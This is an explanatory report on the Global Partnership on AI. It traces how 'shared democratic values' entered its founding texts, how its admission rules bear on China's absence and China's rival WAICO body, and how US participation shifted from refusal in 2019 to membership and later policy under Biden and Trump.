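# The Global Partnership on AI: democratic membership, China's absence and the changing role of the United States

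## What is the Global Partnership on AI, and when did it become a partnership of democracies?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and invited experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020, two years after Canada and France first proposed a similar body. Its secretariat is at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris, an organisation of 38 mostly rich market democracies. Membership has since more than tripled, to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

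The founders committed themselves to "our shared democratic values", and much of the later argument over who belongs in GPAI stems from that phrase. In 2018, however, Canada and France had described the planned body in terms of human rights and modelled it on the United Nations' climate panel. Democracy was first mentioned in a draft in May 2019. The G7 leaders left it out when they wrote about the project that August, and it became part of the agreed language only in May and June 2020.

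### What GPAI does

GPAI produces reports, datasets, software tools and small applied projects. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which its council approved in Tokyo that November, membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations, and governments may ignore experts' recommendations, so GPAI is not a regulator. Members concentrate on putting existing principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". They exclude national defence from their work, so GPAI is not a military alliance either.

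The founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the 2022 rules, a council of ministers meets once a year and makes the final decisions, while officials from the same governments meet three times a year. The experts come from universities, companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They serve as individuals, without pay, and need not be citizens of a member country. A steering committee of six governments and six experts links the governments and the experts.

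The secretariat at the OECD serves the governments. At the launch, centres in Montréal and Paris supported the experts, and the OECD now lists a third centre in Tokyo. According to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore, the French computing institute Inria ran the Paris centre and supported the groups on work and innovation, while the Montréal centre supported the other two groups. Although the secretariat was at the OECD, members paid for it in equal voluntary shares, and every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity whose opinions were not the OECD's.

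### The OECD AI Principles

The values that GPAI's members profess to share come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up, and the OECD calls all who do so, members included, adherents. The first half contains the five OECD AI Principles: AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have people who are accountable for it. The second half contains advice to governments on matters such as research funding, data infrastructure and retraining workers.

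Democracy appears in the second principle, under which "AI actors" should "respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" throughout an AI system's development and use. The OECD defines AI actors as the organisations and individuals that play an active part in a system's life cycle, including those that deploy or operate it. This includes a government running a welfare algorithm, so the principle applies to states, but only as users of AI. The examples that follow include freedom, privacy, non-discrimination, fairness, social justice and labour rights, but not elections, opposition parties or newspapers. A country with one dominant party could therefore accept the principle in full without changing how it chooses its parliament.

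In May 2024, ministers revised the text to move "democratic values" up into the heading of the principle and to add a clause on addressing misinformation amplified by AI while respecting freedom of expression. These changes give democratic values more weight than they had when GPAI began, but the principle still concerns how people build and use AI and sets no test for how a country governs itself.

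### From a climate panel to "shared democratic values"

Canada and France made their first joint call for the project on 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's summit of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* proposed an "international study group" of government experts, scientists, business people and civil society that could work independently. The two governments wanted AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". This wording, which does not mention democracy, recurs almost unchanged in nearly every later text about the project.

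In December 2018 the two governments named the group the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) and gave it a mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published. The panel was to write reports and assessments at its members' request, drawing on six perspectives, including respect for human rights, cultural diversity and "geopolitical developments". The mandate does not contain the word democracy or any condition for membership.

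The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess the state of climate research for governments. Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, wrote that the IPCC had built a common base of facts on a very uncertain subject, which governments used on the way to the Paris Agreement. He thought an IPAI might do the same for AI and find common ground "despite intense competitive dynamics". Including rivals in such a panel makes sense because facts that only one camp has checked will not persuade the other.

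The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, rejected the analogy, arguing that climate science has an objective truth to find, whereas much of the dispute over AI concerns ethics and how a country weighs technological progress against economic disruption. The think tank was arguing against the panel, but its objection also bears on membership. If the work is mostly about values, members need to share some values from the start, and a partnership of like-minded countries makes more sense than a universal panel.

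The next text moved much closer to a partnership of democracies. On 16 May 2019, at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Canada and France released a draft for discussion, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. It lists ten values that participants would commit to. Item 3.8 is a promise to "promote and protect democratic values, including democratic institutions and processes", and also names the rule of law, the free market, human rights, a free press, access to information and room for civil society.

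This is the most demanding language in the series. A country has or lacks a free press and democratic institutions regardless of what it does with AI. The drafters did leave some leeway by recognizing that the values might conflict, in which case participants would set priorities "as appropriate". Still, a government that controlled its newspapers would have had trouble signing in good faith.

Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU as having shown interest by May. The United States was not on the list, and its resistance lasted another year.

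In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders of the G7 and four guest countries only "acknowledge" the initiative, now called the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and do not launch it. They describe the AI they want to support with the 2018 formula, which puts human rights first and does not mention democracy. The strategy does discuss democracy elsewhere, but not in connection with GPAI. Four paragraphs earlier, the leaders say they are determined to "reinforce our democracies" against foreign interference, and in the paragraph just before, they worry about what AI may do to democracy.

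On 28 May 2020, the G7 science ministers met by video and agreed to launch GPAI in order to advance AI that "reflects our shared democratic values". Two White House officials, Kelvin Droegemeier and Michael Kratsios, led the meeting, according to IEEE-USA, an American engineers' association. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed on 15 June. In its second sentence, the members pledge to support AI that respects human rights, basic freedoms and "our shared democratic values", and they refer the reader to the OECD Recommendation for the meaning of those values.

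The pledge to democracy is more prominent than in the 2019 draft but has less content. Democracy has moved from eighth place on a list of ten to the sentence that states what the members support. A reference to the OECD text, which is milder, replaces the free press, the free market and democratic institutions. The 2018 formula remains in the next paragraph of the joint statement, where the founders describe GPAI's purpose. It also remains in the 2022 rules, where the mission statement begins with human rights and "democratic values" appear only in the annex that reproduces the OECD AI Principles.

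### The fifteen founders

All seven G7 countries signed: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The European Union was the fifteenth founder, though its formal accession was still under way at the time. The OECD's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on data governance* puts the founders' combined population at 2.5 billion, which was about a third of the world. More than half of those people lived in India. India and Singapore were the only founding countries outside the OECD.

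Singapore is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "shared democratic values". One party has governed there since 1959. Freedom House, an American group that scores political rights and civil liberties around the world, gave the country 50 points out of 100 in its 2020 report, *Singapore*, and rated it "Partly Free". The group found elections largely free of fraud but unfair, because electoral rules and a friendly press favoured the ruling party. Companies with links to the government owned all the domestic newspapers and broadcasters. A law of May 2019 let ministers decide that online content was false and order its correction or removal.

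One organisation's scoring is open to dispute, and Singapore does hold contested elections. Even so, it would have been an awkward signatory to item 3.8 of the 2019 draft, which covers a free press and space for civil society, although it was a natural fit for the OECD AI Principles. The founding membership is therefore easier to explain if "democratic values" meant an outlook on AI than if it meant a type of political system.

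### What the wording can reveal about motives

The texts show that between August 2019 and May 2020 the G7 governments went from acknowledging a project grounded in human rights to launching one that reflected democratic values. Their reasons are much harder to determine from the texts, and the evidence is mixed.

Canada and France's 2018 mandate mentioned neither democracy nor China, but France was already thinking about both. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, delivered to the UN's Internet Governance Forum on 12 November 2018, a few weeks before the mandate, Macron (2018) said that "not all governments are equal". He contrasted a "Californian" internet, run by unelected private companies, with a "Chinese" one under a dominant state. He professed great respect for the Chinese model but added that France did not share its "democratic preferences". Later in the same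 speech he promised to lead the creation of an IPCC for AI. The speech makes it difficult to believe that the two countries began with an apolitical scientific panel that was politicised later.

This does not make the panel an anti-Chinese project. Macron's remarks on China concerned the regulation of the internet, and he did not connect them with the panel or propose to exclude anyone. He wanted the panel to have the full support of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, to which China belongs. He seems to have wanted both a distinct democratic path for Europe and a scientific body with a wide scope.

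The appearance of the phrase in 2020 is just as ambiguous. It may reflect a decision to line up against China, now that the United States had joined, or it may be ordinary diplomatic copying. The OECD's digital committee had approved its final draft of the Recommendation in March 2019, two months before item 3.8 appeared, and many of the same governments took part in both sets of talks. By the spring of 2020 the phrase was circulating in G7 texts on other subjects. In the preamble to their declaration of 28 May, the science ministers of the G7 (2020) recalled their leaders' call for a pandemic response "consistent with our democratic values". Officials who write such documents reuse language their governments have already cleared. Nearly all the countries that had come forward by then were established democracies, so the phrase may also partly have described a group that already existed.

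These explanations are compatible, and choosing between them requires evidence from outside the founding texts, especially what American officials said about China while deciding whether to join. The texts do show that the founders were willing to call themselves democratic in public, and that they tied the word to an AI standard that countries outside the OECD could also accept. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI, under a plan GPAI (2024) had drawn up the month before, and the merged body kept the GPAI name.

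## Who counted as like-minded, and why is China outside?

GPAI's rules did not bar China. The 2022 terms of reference opened membership to "countries and the European Union" and excluded no country by name. Before the 2024 merger, a government that wanted to join had to send a letter, endorse the OECD AI Principles and win enough support from existing members. China would have had trouble winning that support. The principles would have been less of an obstacle, because China had endorsed nearly the same text in June 2019, a year before GPAI existed.

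### The admission test

An application began with a letter of intent to the secretariat. For countries hoping to join in 2023, GPAI asked for the letter by 1 June, signed by a minister or an ambassador with equivalent powers. In it, the government gave its reasons for joining and confirmed that it endorsed the values in the OECD Recommendation. It could do this by adhering to the Recommendation or by endorsing the copy of the principles annexed to GPAI's own rules. The second route was easier because a sentence in the letter was enough.

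Officials then assessed the applicant on three criteria, which GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) reproduces: its commitment to responsible AI and the shared values, how actively it promoted responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and how much AI expertise its region had. The last criterion has little to do with like-mindedness and could have counted against poorer countries. In the 2022 rules, GPAI softened it by telling assessors to allow for differences between regions.

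In 2021 the steering committee, which included both experts and governments, made the assessment. The 2022 rules gave that job to the executive council, which consists only of governments, and limited the steering committee to submitting its views. Ministers made the final decision. An applicant was admitted without a vote unless a member objected, in which case admission required a two-thirds majority. By 2023 GPAI had 29 members, counting the EU, so if everyone voted, ten members could block a country but the United States could not do so alone. A rejected country could apply again.

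The 2021 paper is the closest GPAI came to defining "like-minded". A subcommittee wrote it so that members would judge applications consistently. It described the common foundation of like-mindedness as "alignment on values with the OECD Recommendation on AI". The subcommittee also drafted questions for the letter of intent. Many are about money and skills, such as five years of government spending on AI research or the number of AI patents, but one required applicants to name and briefly describe their laws and policies on digital surveillance, online content restrictions, privacy and cross-border transfers of personal data. A government that censored heavily would have had to describe its censorship or leave it out, and readers could have checked the answer.

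Because a government's account of itself is weak evidence, the subcommittee suggested eleven outside metrics to supplement it. Three measure technical strength in AI, and the other eight concern values. Some of the eight deal directly with AI, such as an index of AI surveillance, but three are general ratings of freedom or democracy. These come from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) and V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that surveys experts on each country.

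The democracy ratings fit poorly with a definition based on the OECD AI Principles, because Freedom House's score measures little except how a country governs itself. The subcommittee's reason for using them was that general values "may influence how AI is developed and used". This is plausible, since a state without independent courts has fewer ways to stop its police from misusing facial recognition. Still, using the ratings meant treating elections, opposition parties and newspapers as evidence, although the founders had left them out of the definition. The paper gives no weights or pass mark, so it is unclear how much the ratings counted. Singapore, already a founding member, would have fallen short of any pass mark above 50 on Freedom House's scale.

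Membership stayed conditional after admission. Under the 2022 rules, the steering committee or the executive council could vote by simple majority to review whether a member was acting consistently with the shared values. The member could submit information for a written report. Ministers could then end its membership by a two-thirds vote, and an expelled country could reapply after addressing the report's concerns. The standard was again the OECD text, so a rigged election would have mattered only if members read "democratic values" broadly.

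### How China would have fared

China would have scored higher than almost every existing member on expertise, but lower than all of them on the democracy ratings. Freedom House gave it 9 points out of 100 in its 2021 report, the year of the metrics paper, and 9 again in 2025. V-Dem rated China a closed autocracy and the EIU rated it an authoritarian regime, the lowest category in each index, and neither had changed its rating by 2025.

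The political scientist Steven Feldstein compiled the surveillance index in 2019 to record which governments used AI for surveillance. He found at least 75 among the 176 countries he covered, including about half of the advanced democracies. He did not try to separate lawful uses from abusive ones, so a listing was not in itself evidence of abuse. China would have appeared on the index alongside the United States. A member that wanted to object to Chinese surveillance would have needed to argue from what the police did with the technology, most naturally under the human rights criterion.

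So a government that wanted to keep China out had plenty of grounds, but it would have had to rely on judgement because it had no rule to cite. The published procedure cannot support the separate claim that China applied and GPAI turned it down. A refusal would have required a letter from Beijing and an objection from at least one member, and neither the terms of reference nor the guidance for applicants lists who applied.

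People may also mean that nobody invited China, which would be only a limited explanation because a country had to contact GPAI's secretariat itself to join. Under the 2022 rules, however, officials were supposed to cultivate prospective members from under-represented regions. An invitation would have mattered more in 2019 and early 2020, when Canada and France were still gathering the founders.

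### The principles China had already endorsed

China belongs to the G20, as do Russia and Saudi Arabia. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the G20's ministers agreed on a set of AI principles, which their leaders welcomed at the Osaka summit later that month. The ministers openly drew their text from the OECD's and repeated its five AI Principles, including the line that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China had therefore accepted the words that GPAI would use to define like-mindedness when it launched a year later.

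The G20 leaders were only welcoming a non-binding annex to a declaration that also covered trade, climate and other subjects, and nobody was going to review whether they followed it. The Chinese government also describes its own political system as a democracy, and made that case in a long official paper in 2021, so it could accept the phrase without conceding anything. Endorsement alone would have qualified the whole G20 for GPAI, but GPAI also asked for evidence of a country's conduct.

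After this episode, members could not defend China's absence by saying that it rejected the principles. They had to say that China interpreted the principles differently or did not follow them, which is harder to argue in a diplomatic meeting.

### Should China have been a member?

The best-known public argument about including China concerned a different gathering, the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government invited China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wanted the invitation withdrawn because, she said, Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

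Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes the fuller case for caution in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, an Asian studies institute in Bratislava. He was writing about China's own organisation and did not discuss membership of GPAI, but his view of how international bodies work applies to both. He argues that they matter for the principles they announce, but also because they bring governments together, train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards, which gradually shapes what counts as good practice. He thinks China uses such channels to promote "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state may run its digital sphere as it likes, largely free of international human rights law. If he is right, a seat in GPAI would have been valuable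 to Beijing even if China never won a vote there.

A good reply to this is that GPAI would have been of little use to anyone who captured it. Its work bound nobody, and China would have had one vote among some thirty. Chinese experts could in principle take part without their government. The reply is less convincing about day-to-day work. GPAI worked by showing what responsible AI looks like in practice, so its members needed to agree on what counted as responsible. They nominated experts and sat on the council that approved projects, and a project on AI in policing, for example, would have been difficult to agree on if China had been a member.

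The case for including China starts with its importance in AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which ranked among the top three on one independent index in August 2026. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and modify it, and it costs much less to run than the leading American models. Governments far from China will regulate, buy and depend on Chinese systems, so a partnership on the responsible use of AI needs contact with the government that has authority over their makers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Miailhe had earlier made a similar argument for an AI panel modelled on the climate one.

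Even if all of this is right, GPAI may not have been the right place to include China. Guterres was speaking for universal institutions, such as the UN. The hosts of the Bletchley summit divided the work. On the first day China, the United States, the EU and some two dozen other countries signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. On the second day a smaller group, which the British government called like-minded, agreed with leading companies on testing new models for safety. China was not part of that group. Rivals can agree that an accident would be bad for everyone without sharing any view of human rights. GPAI had no equivalent of the first day, because it made shared values a condition of membership. This seems defensible for work on fairness, privacy and labour, but it was a worse arrangement for any subject where the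 main need was to have all the large AI powers present.

### The organisation China built

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups" formed along ideological lines to hold other countries back. It named no such group, but the Global Partnership on AI, which began from shared democratic values, was an obvious candidate. Two of the initiative's other ideas became more important later, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for Europe's standards bodies. These were respect for national sovereignty in how states deploy AI, and AI as a global public good, under the UN, to narrow the gap between rich and poor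 countries.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing itself, a year after the proposal.

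On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", in the words of *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China's legislature had just become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for state news agency Xinhua. A Chinese official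 told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to enlarge the organisation greatly, mostly with countries from the Global South.

Its first 37 members have about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of the world's population, and more than 40 per cent of those people live in China. A Chinese estimate reported by SESEC, that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, is therefore somewhat high for population. The members include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, so Western commentary that places them all in the Global South is right only if those three count as part of it.

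SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI oriented towards developing countries. A council of member states takes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council can create working groups and admit observers, but SESEC mentions no standing body of independent experts like the one that shared GPAI's steering committee with governments. WAICO professes to be open to any state, with no assessment of conduct, whereas GPAI asked applicants what they were doing about responsible AI. WAICO's appeal is mainly in what it offers. Its first priority is to help members build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and technology, and it also plans to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. China has already spoken of 5,000 training places for developing countries, through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union.

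There is little evidence that the democracies drove China to promote its own organisation by leaving it out of GPAI. China complained about exclusive groups, but it also wanted things that GPAI membership would not have given it, above all an organisation on its own soil in which governments decide and sovereignty comes first. Its invitation to the Bletchley summit did not change its course either, though a single summit is not much of a test. Exclusion probably did make China's organisation easier to promote, because one that is open to all looks better next to one that assesses its applicants.

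Three GPAI members, Brazil, Serbia and Senegal, were among the original 29 signatories in SESEC's full list. Brazil and Serbia attracted the most notice. Serbia is the most striking case because it had hosted GPAI's summit in Belgrade as recently as December 2024. None of the 38 OECD countries is on the list of 37, and neither are India and Singapore, the two GPAI founders from outside the OECD.

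Caster called Serbia's signature a wake-up call for Europe because it lends early legitimacy to an organisation that he expects to make China's approach seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, was more sceptical in the same collection. On present evidence, she sees WAICO mostly as a container for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and thinks its attraction is access to AI capabilities. If she is right, the overlap in membership is easy to explain. Senegal can want both China's training places and association with GPAI's members, and joining WAICO need not indicate much about its values.

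The membership conditions in GPAI's 2022 rules do not forbid joining another organisation such as WAICO, and a review would have had to show that the country was acting against the OECD text. WAICO's declared aims, which include safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, are hard to fault by that standard. A complaint against Brazil, Serbia or Senegal would have to rest on something they did with AI after signing.

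## Why did the United States refuse, then join, and what has it done since?

The United States stayed out of the planned panel for almost two years because the Trump administration feared that the panel would hold back American technology companies and duplicate the OECD's work. It joined in May 2020, still under Trump, after negotiators had agreed that the panel would not make rules and had given the OECD a central place. Officials presented the change mainly as a response to China. The Biden administration remained a member but put most of its new effort into other forums. The second Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and has built its own grouping, but it has not left GPAI.

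### The refusal, 2018 to early 2020

The Trump administration did not object to AI principles for democracies if they came from the OECD. On 21 May 2019, the day before ministers adopted the OECD Recommendation, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios spoke at the OECD in Paris. According to the text in LittleSis' *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*, he said that "America and like-minded democracies of the world" were about to commit to common principles. He also warned that "onerous and duplicative regulations" would give authoritarian governments an advantage. Alexander (2019), giving the Commerce Department's view in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, called the OECD unique because its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and saw it as a place to promote "a pro-innovation agenda".

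Less than a week before Kratsios's speech, the United States had been the only G7 member to express no interest in the Franco-Canadian panel, according to the G7's *Chair's Summary*. American officials were choosing between the OECD, whose principles they had helped to write, and a new panel that Canada and France would lead. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), both countries saw the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach to technology. If that is right, the Americans had some reason to be suspicious.

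By January 2020 the other six G7 countries had agreed to go ahead with the partnership and hoped to launch it within months. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, said after meeting Kratsios that there was "a common consensus but for one country". Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* summarises a *Wired* report in which Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, explained the American position and raised two objections.

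Parker's first worry was that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She thought it unethical to restrict AI so much that people would no longer want to use it. Nobody planned to make the group's guidance binding, so she was presumably worried about its influence on governments that were writing laws. The European Commission was then about to publish its own plans for AI. Staying out offered American companies little protection. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, pointed out that they operate worldwide and might have to follow rules developed by the rest of the G7 anyway.

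Her second objection, that the group would duplicate the OECD's work, was stronger. The OECD already had AI principles and a network of experts, and in February 2020 it opened an observatory to collect and compare national AI policies. Canada and France responded by planning to give the OECD part of the job. Science|Business reported early on that the partnership's policy discussions would start from the OECD, Montréal and Paris. The OECD said the partnership would add long-term thinking from scientists and other experts.

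This reduced the rivalry but left two groups of experts working on similar questions. The OECD's group then produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking incidents, while GPAI's experts and governments disagreed about what GPAI was for. Parker's prediction was therefore fairly accurate, and four years later the two bodies merged.

O also argued that Western countries that did not want a Chinese model, in which the state uses AI to control the population, needed "some rules that must be common", as TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) quotes him. The White House's science and technology office said instead that the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its partners to remain the "global hubs of innovation". The two governments agreed about the threat but disagreed about whether common rules would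 help democracies resist it or slow them down.

### The reversal of May 2020

Kratsios, by then the White House's chief technology officer, announced the change in an op-ed for *The Wall Street Journal* on 27 May, which the White House excerpted as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and to assign people colour codes that determined whether they could go out. He argued that nations faced "a stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail. The G7, then chaired by the United States, would therefore launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries".

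He gave a second reason in an interview with the Associated Press the next day, carried in WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). He said Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. But he also said the Americans had "worked very hard to make it clear" that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". These statements are somewhat at odds, because a body that sets no standards cannot offer an alternative to those under discussion at the UN. Its members could still use it to coordinate or set an example.

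American officials stressed China most as their reason for joining, and the two countries were already in a trade war. But China alone cannot explain the reversal, because O had made the same argument in January without persuading the White House. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) suggested that American officials feared leaving China with too much influence in the group, which is hard to believe because China was not a member. They could more reasonably have feared that the democracies would look divided.

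Kratsios used the pandemic as his main example, and it gave GPAI an uncontroversial first task. It may also have added some urgency. But talks with the Americans had been going on for about a year, so the pandemic probably affected how the decision was presented more than the decision itself.

The G7 presidency better explains the timing. If the United States had kept refusing, it would have chaired the group in the year the other six members launched a partnership without it. By joining, it could host the launch and present GPAI as an American achievement. No official gave this as a reason, so it is an inference.

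Changes to GPAI's design are the only explanation for the US decision to join that addresses Parker's original objections. At the G7 summit in August 2019, France still wanted the new body to propose guidelines for AI development. By the following May, Kratsios said that it would not make policy. Brookings reports that the United States supported hosting GPAI at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation, which met much of the complaint about duplication. If the suggestion came from Washington, American officials were partly responsible for the mild definition of "shared democratic values" that replaced the 2019 draft's references to a free press and democratic institutions.

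According to the same article, the name changed from IPAI to GPAI because the United States joined and its administration wanted no association with the UN's climate panel. That motive is plausible, but the G7 leaders were already using the new name in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. The change was therefore more likely an early concession than a result of membership.

The evidence suggests that the administration found GPAI acceptable because of the concessions, had a reason to join in May because of the G7 presidency, and used China as a public argument for joining. Evidence of the officials' private deliberations could still change this assessment of how much each factor mattered.

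### The Biden years

The United States was already a member when Joe Biden took office in 2021. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, written for the new administration, urged it to work with "like-minded democracies" in existing forums and perhaps in new ones. It also warned that other governments' rules might stifle innovation and discriminate against American firms. People outside the Trump administration therefore shared Parker's worry about regulation.

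The Biden administration stayed in GPAI, and the United States was on its steering committee in June 2024. American policy on GPAI's purpose seems to have changed little. Many of the experts had expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do this elsewhere and that GPAI should develop practical tools.

GPAI's structure also limited what a keen member could do, and an American administration that wanted to lead on AI could do so more easily elsewhere. At the launch, Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years, Science|Business reported. The centres in Montréal and Paris organised most of the substantive work, but according to Brookings' 2024 article, other governments found it nearly impossible to fund centres that belonged to the Canadian and French governments.

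From 2023 the United States worked on AI through several international forums. In the G7's Hiroshima process, it and its partners agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. American officials had kept this kind of norm-setting out of GPAI. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the administration set up an AI Safety Institute, which later convened an international network of similar institutes. At the UN, the United States sponsored a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024.

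Each of these forums had an advantage over GPAI for the purpose. The G7 was small enough to agree quickly, the safety institutes could test models with the companies that made them, and the UN included everyone. GPAI later took on a supporting role. Its current projects include improving the framework companies use to report how they follow the Hiroshima code.

### Policy since 2025

The second Trump administration refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025. The United Kingdom also declined, while China signed. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* counts 57 states and international bodies among the signatories and says the statement covers sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. Vice President J.D. Vance complained in his Paris speech of "hand-wringing about safety".

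The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt more directly with international bodies. It supported cooperation among like-minded nations but said that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It listed the OECD among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. It also criticized Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Kratsios, one of the plan's architects, had made almost the same criticism in 2020. The plan called for American diplomats to argue for lighter rules inside these bodies, which requires staying in them.

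In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) went further in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He accused the UN's new dialogue on AI governance of keeping up a "general atmosphere of fear" and told governments not to join international efforts that were purely symbolic or that took away their self-determination. He did not mention GPAI or the OECD. GPAI's members are free to ignore its recommendations, so it hardly threatens their self-determination, although a critic might call it symbolic.

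He offered American technology instead. New programmes would help other countries pay for American AI systems and fit their own companies' products into them, and Peace Corps volunteers would help install the systems. He promised buyers "strategic autonomy" and said of the infrastructure American companies would build, "They build it; it's yours." But that May, according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), he told an American audience that he wanted developing countries to be "actually reliant on the American tech stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models that AI runs on. A country that owns a data centre full of American chips has limited autonomy if it relies on American suppliers to keep the centre current.

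The administration did sign the New Delhi summit declaration, as did China and the rest of the G7. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and suggests that the administration may be open to such cooperation. This interpretation fits the administration's treatment of GPAI.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of American membership of all intergovernmental organisations. On 7 January 2026 he told his departments to withdraw from 66 of them, including 31 UN bodies. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes neither GPAI nor the OECD. It does include the climate panel on which Canada and France had modelled their project, and several bodies that promote democracy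 or online freedom, such as the Freedom Online Coalition and the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance. A founding commitment to democratic values is therefore unlikely to explain why GPAI was left off the list.

The memorandum gives no reasons for leaving a body off the list. GPAI may have been left off because it sits inside the OECD and has no power over American companies. Its small size is a weaker explanation, since the list includes bodies as obscure as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History. The memorandum describes the president's review as ongoing, so the United States could yet withdraw, but the OECD still listed it as a member in mid-2026.

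How much the United States takes part is less clear. GPAI's council of ministers met in closed session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The summary by GPAI (2026) names only the co-chairs, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea. Kratsios was in India for the wider summit with Ambassador Sergio Gor and senior officials from the State and Commerce Departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It is not public whether any of them attended the council meeting.

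The document's form may also matter. GPAI's members issued declarations after their two meetings in 2024, but this time the co-chairs published a summary in their own names, which does not commit every government to its wording. The text welcomes work on the Hiroshima code, so a summary would have suited a US administration that dislikes codes of conduct, but there is no evidence that the Americans asked for one.

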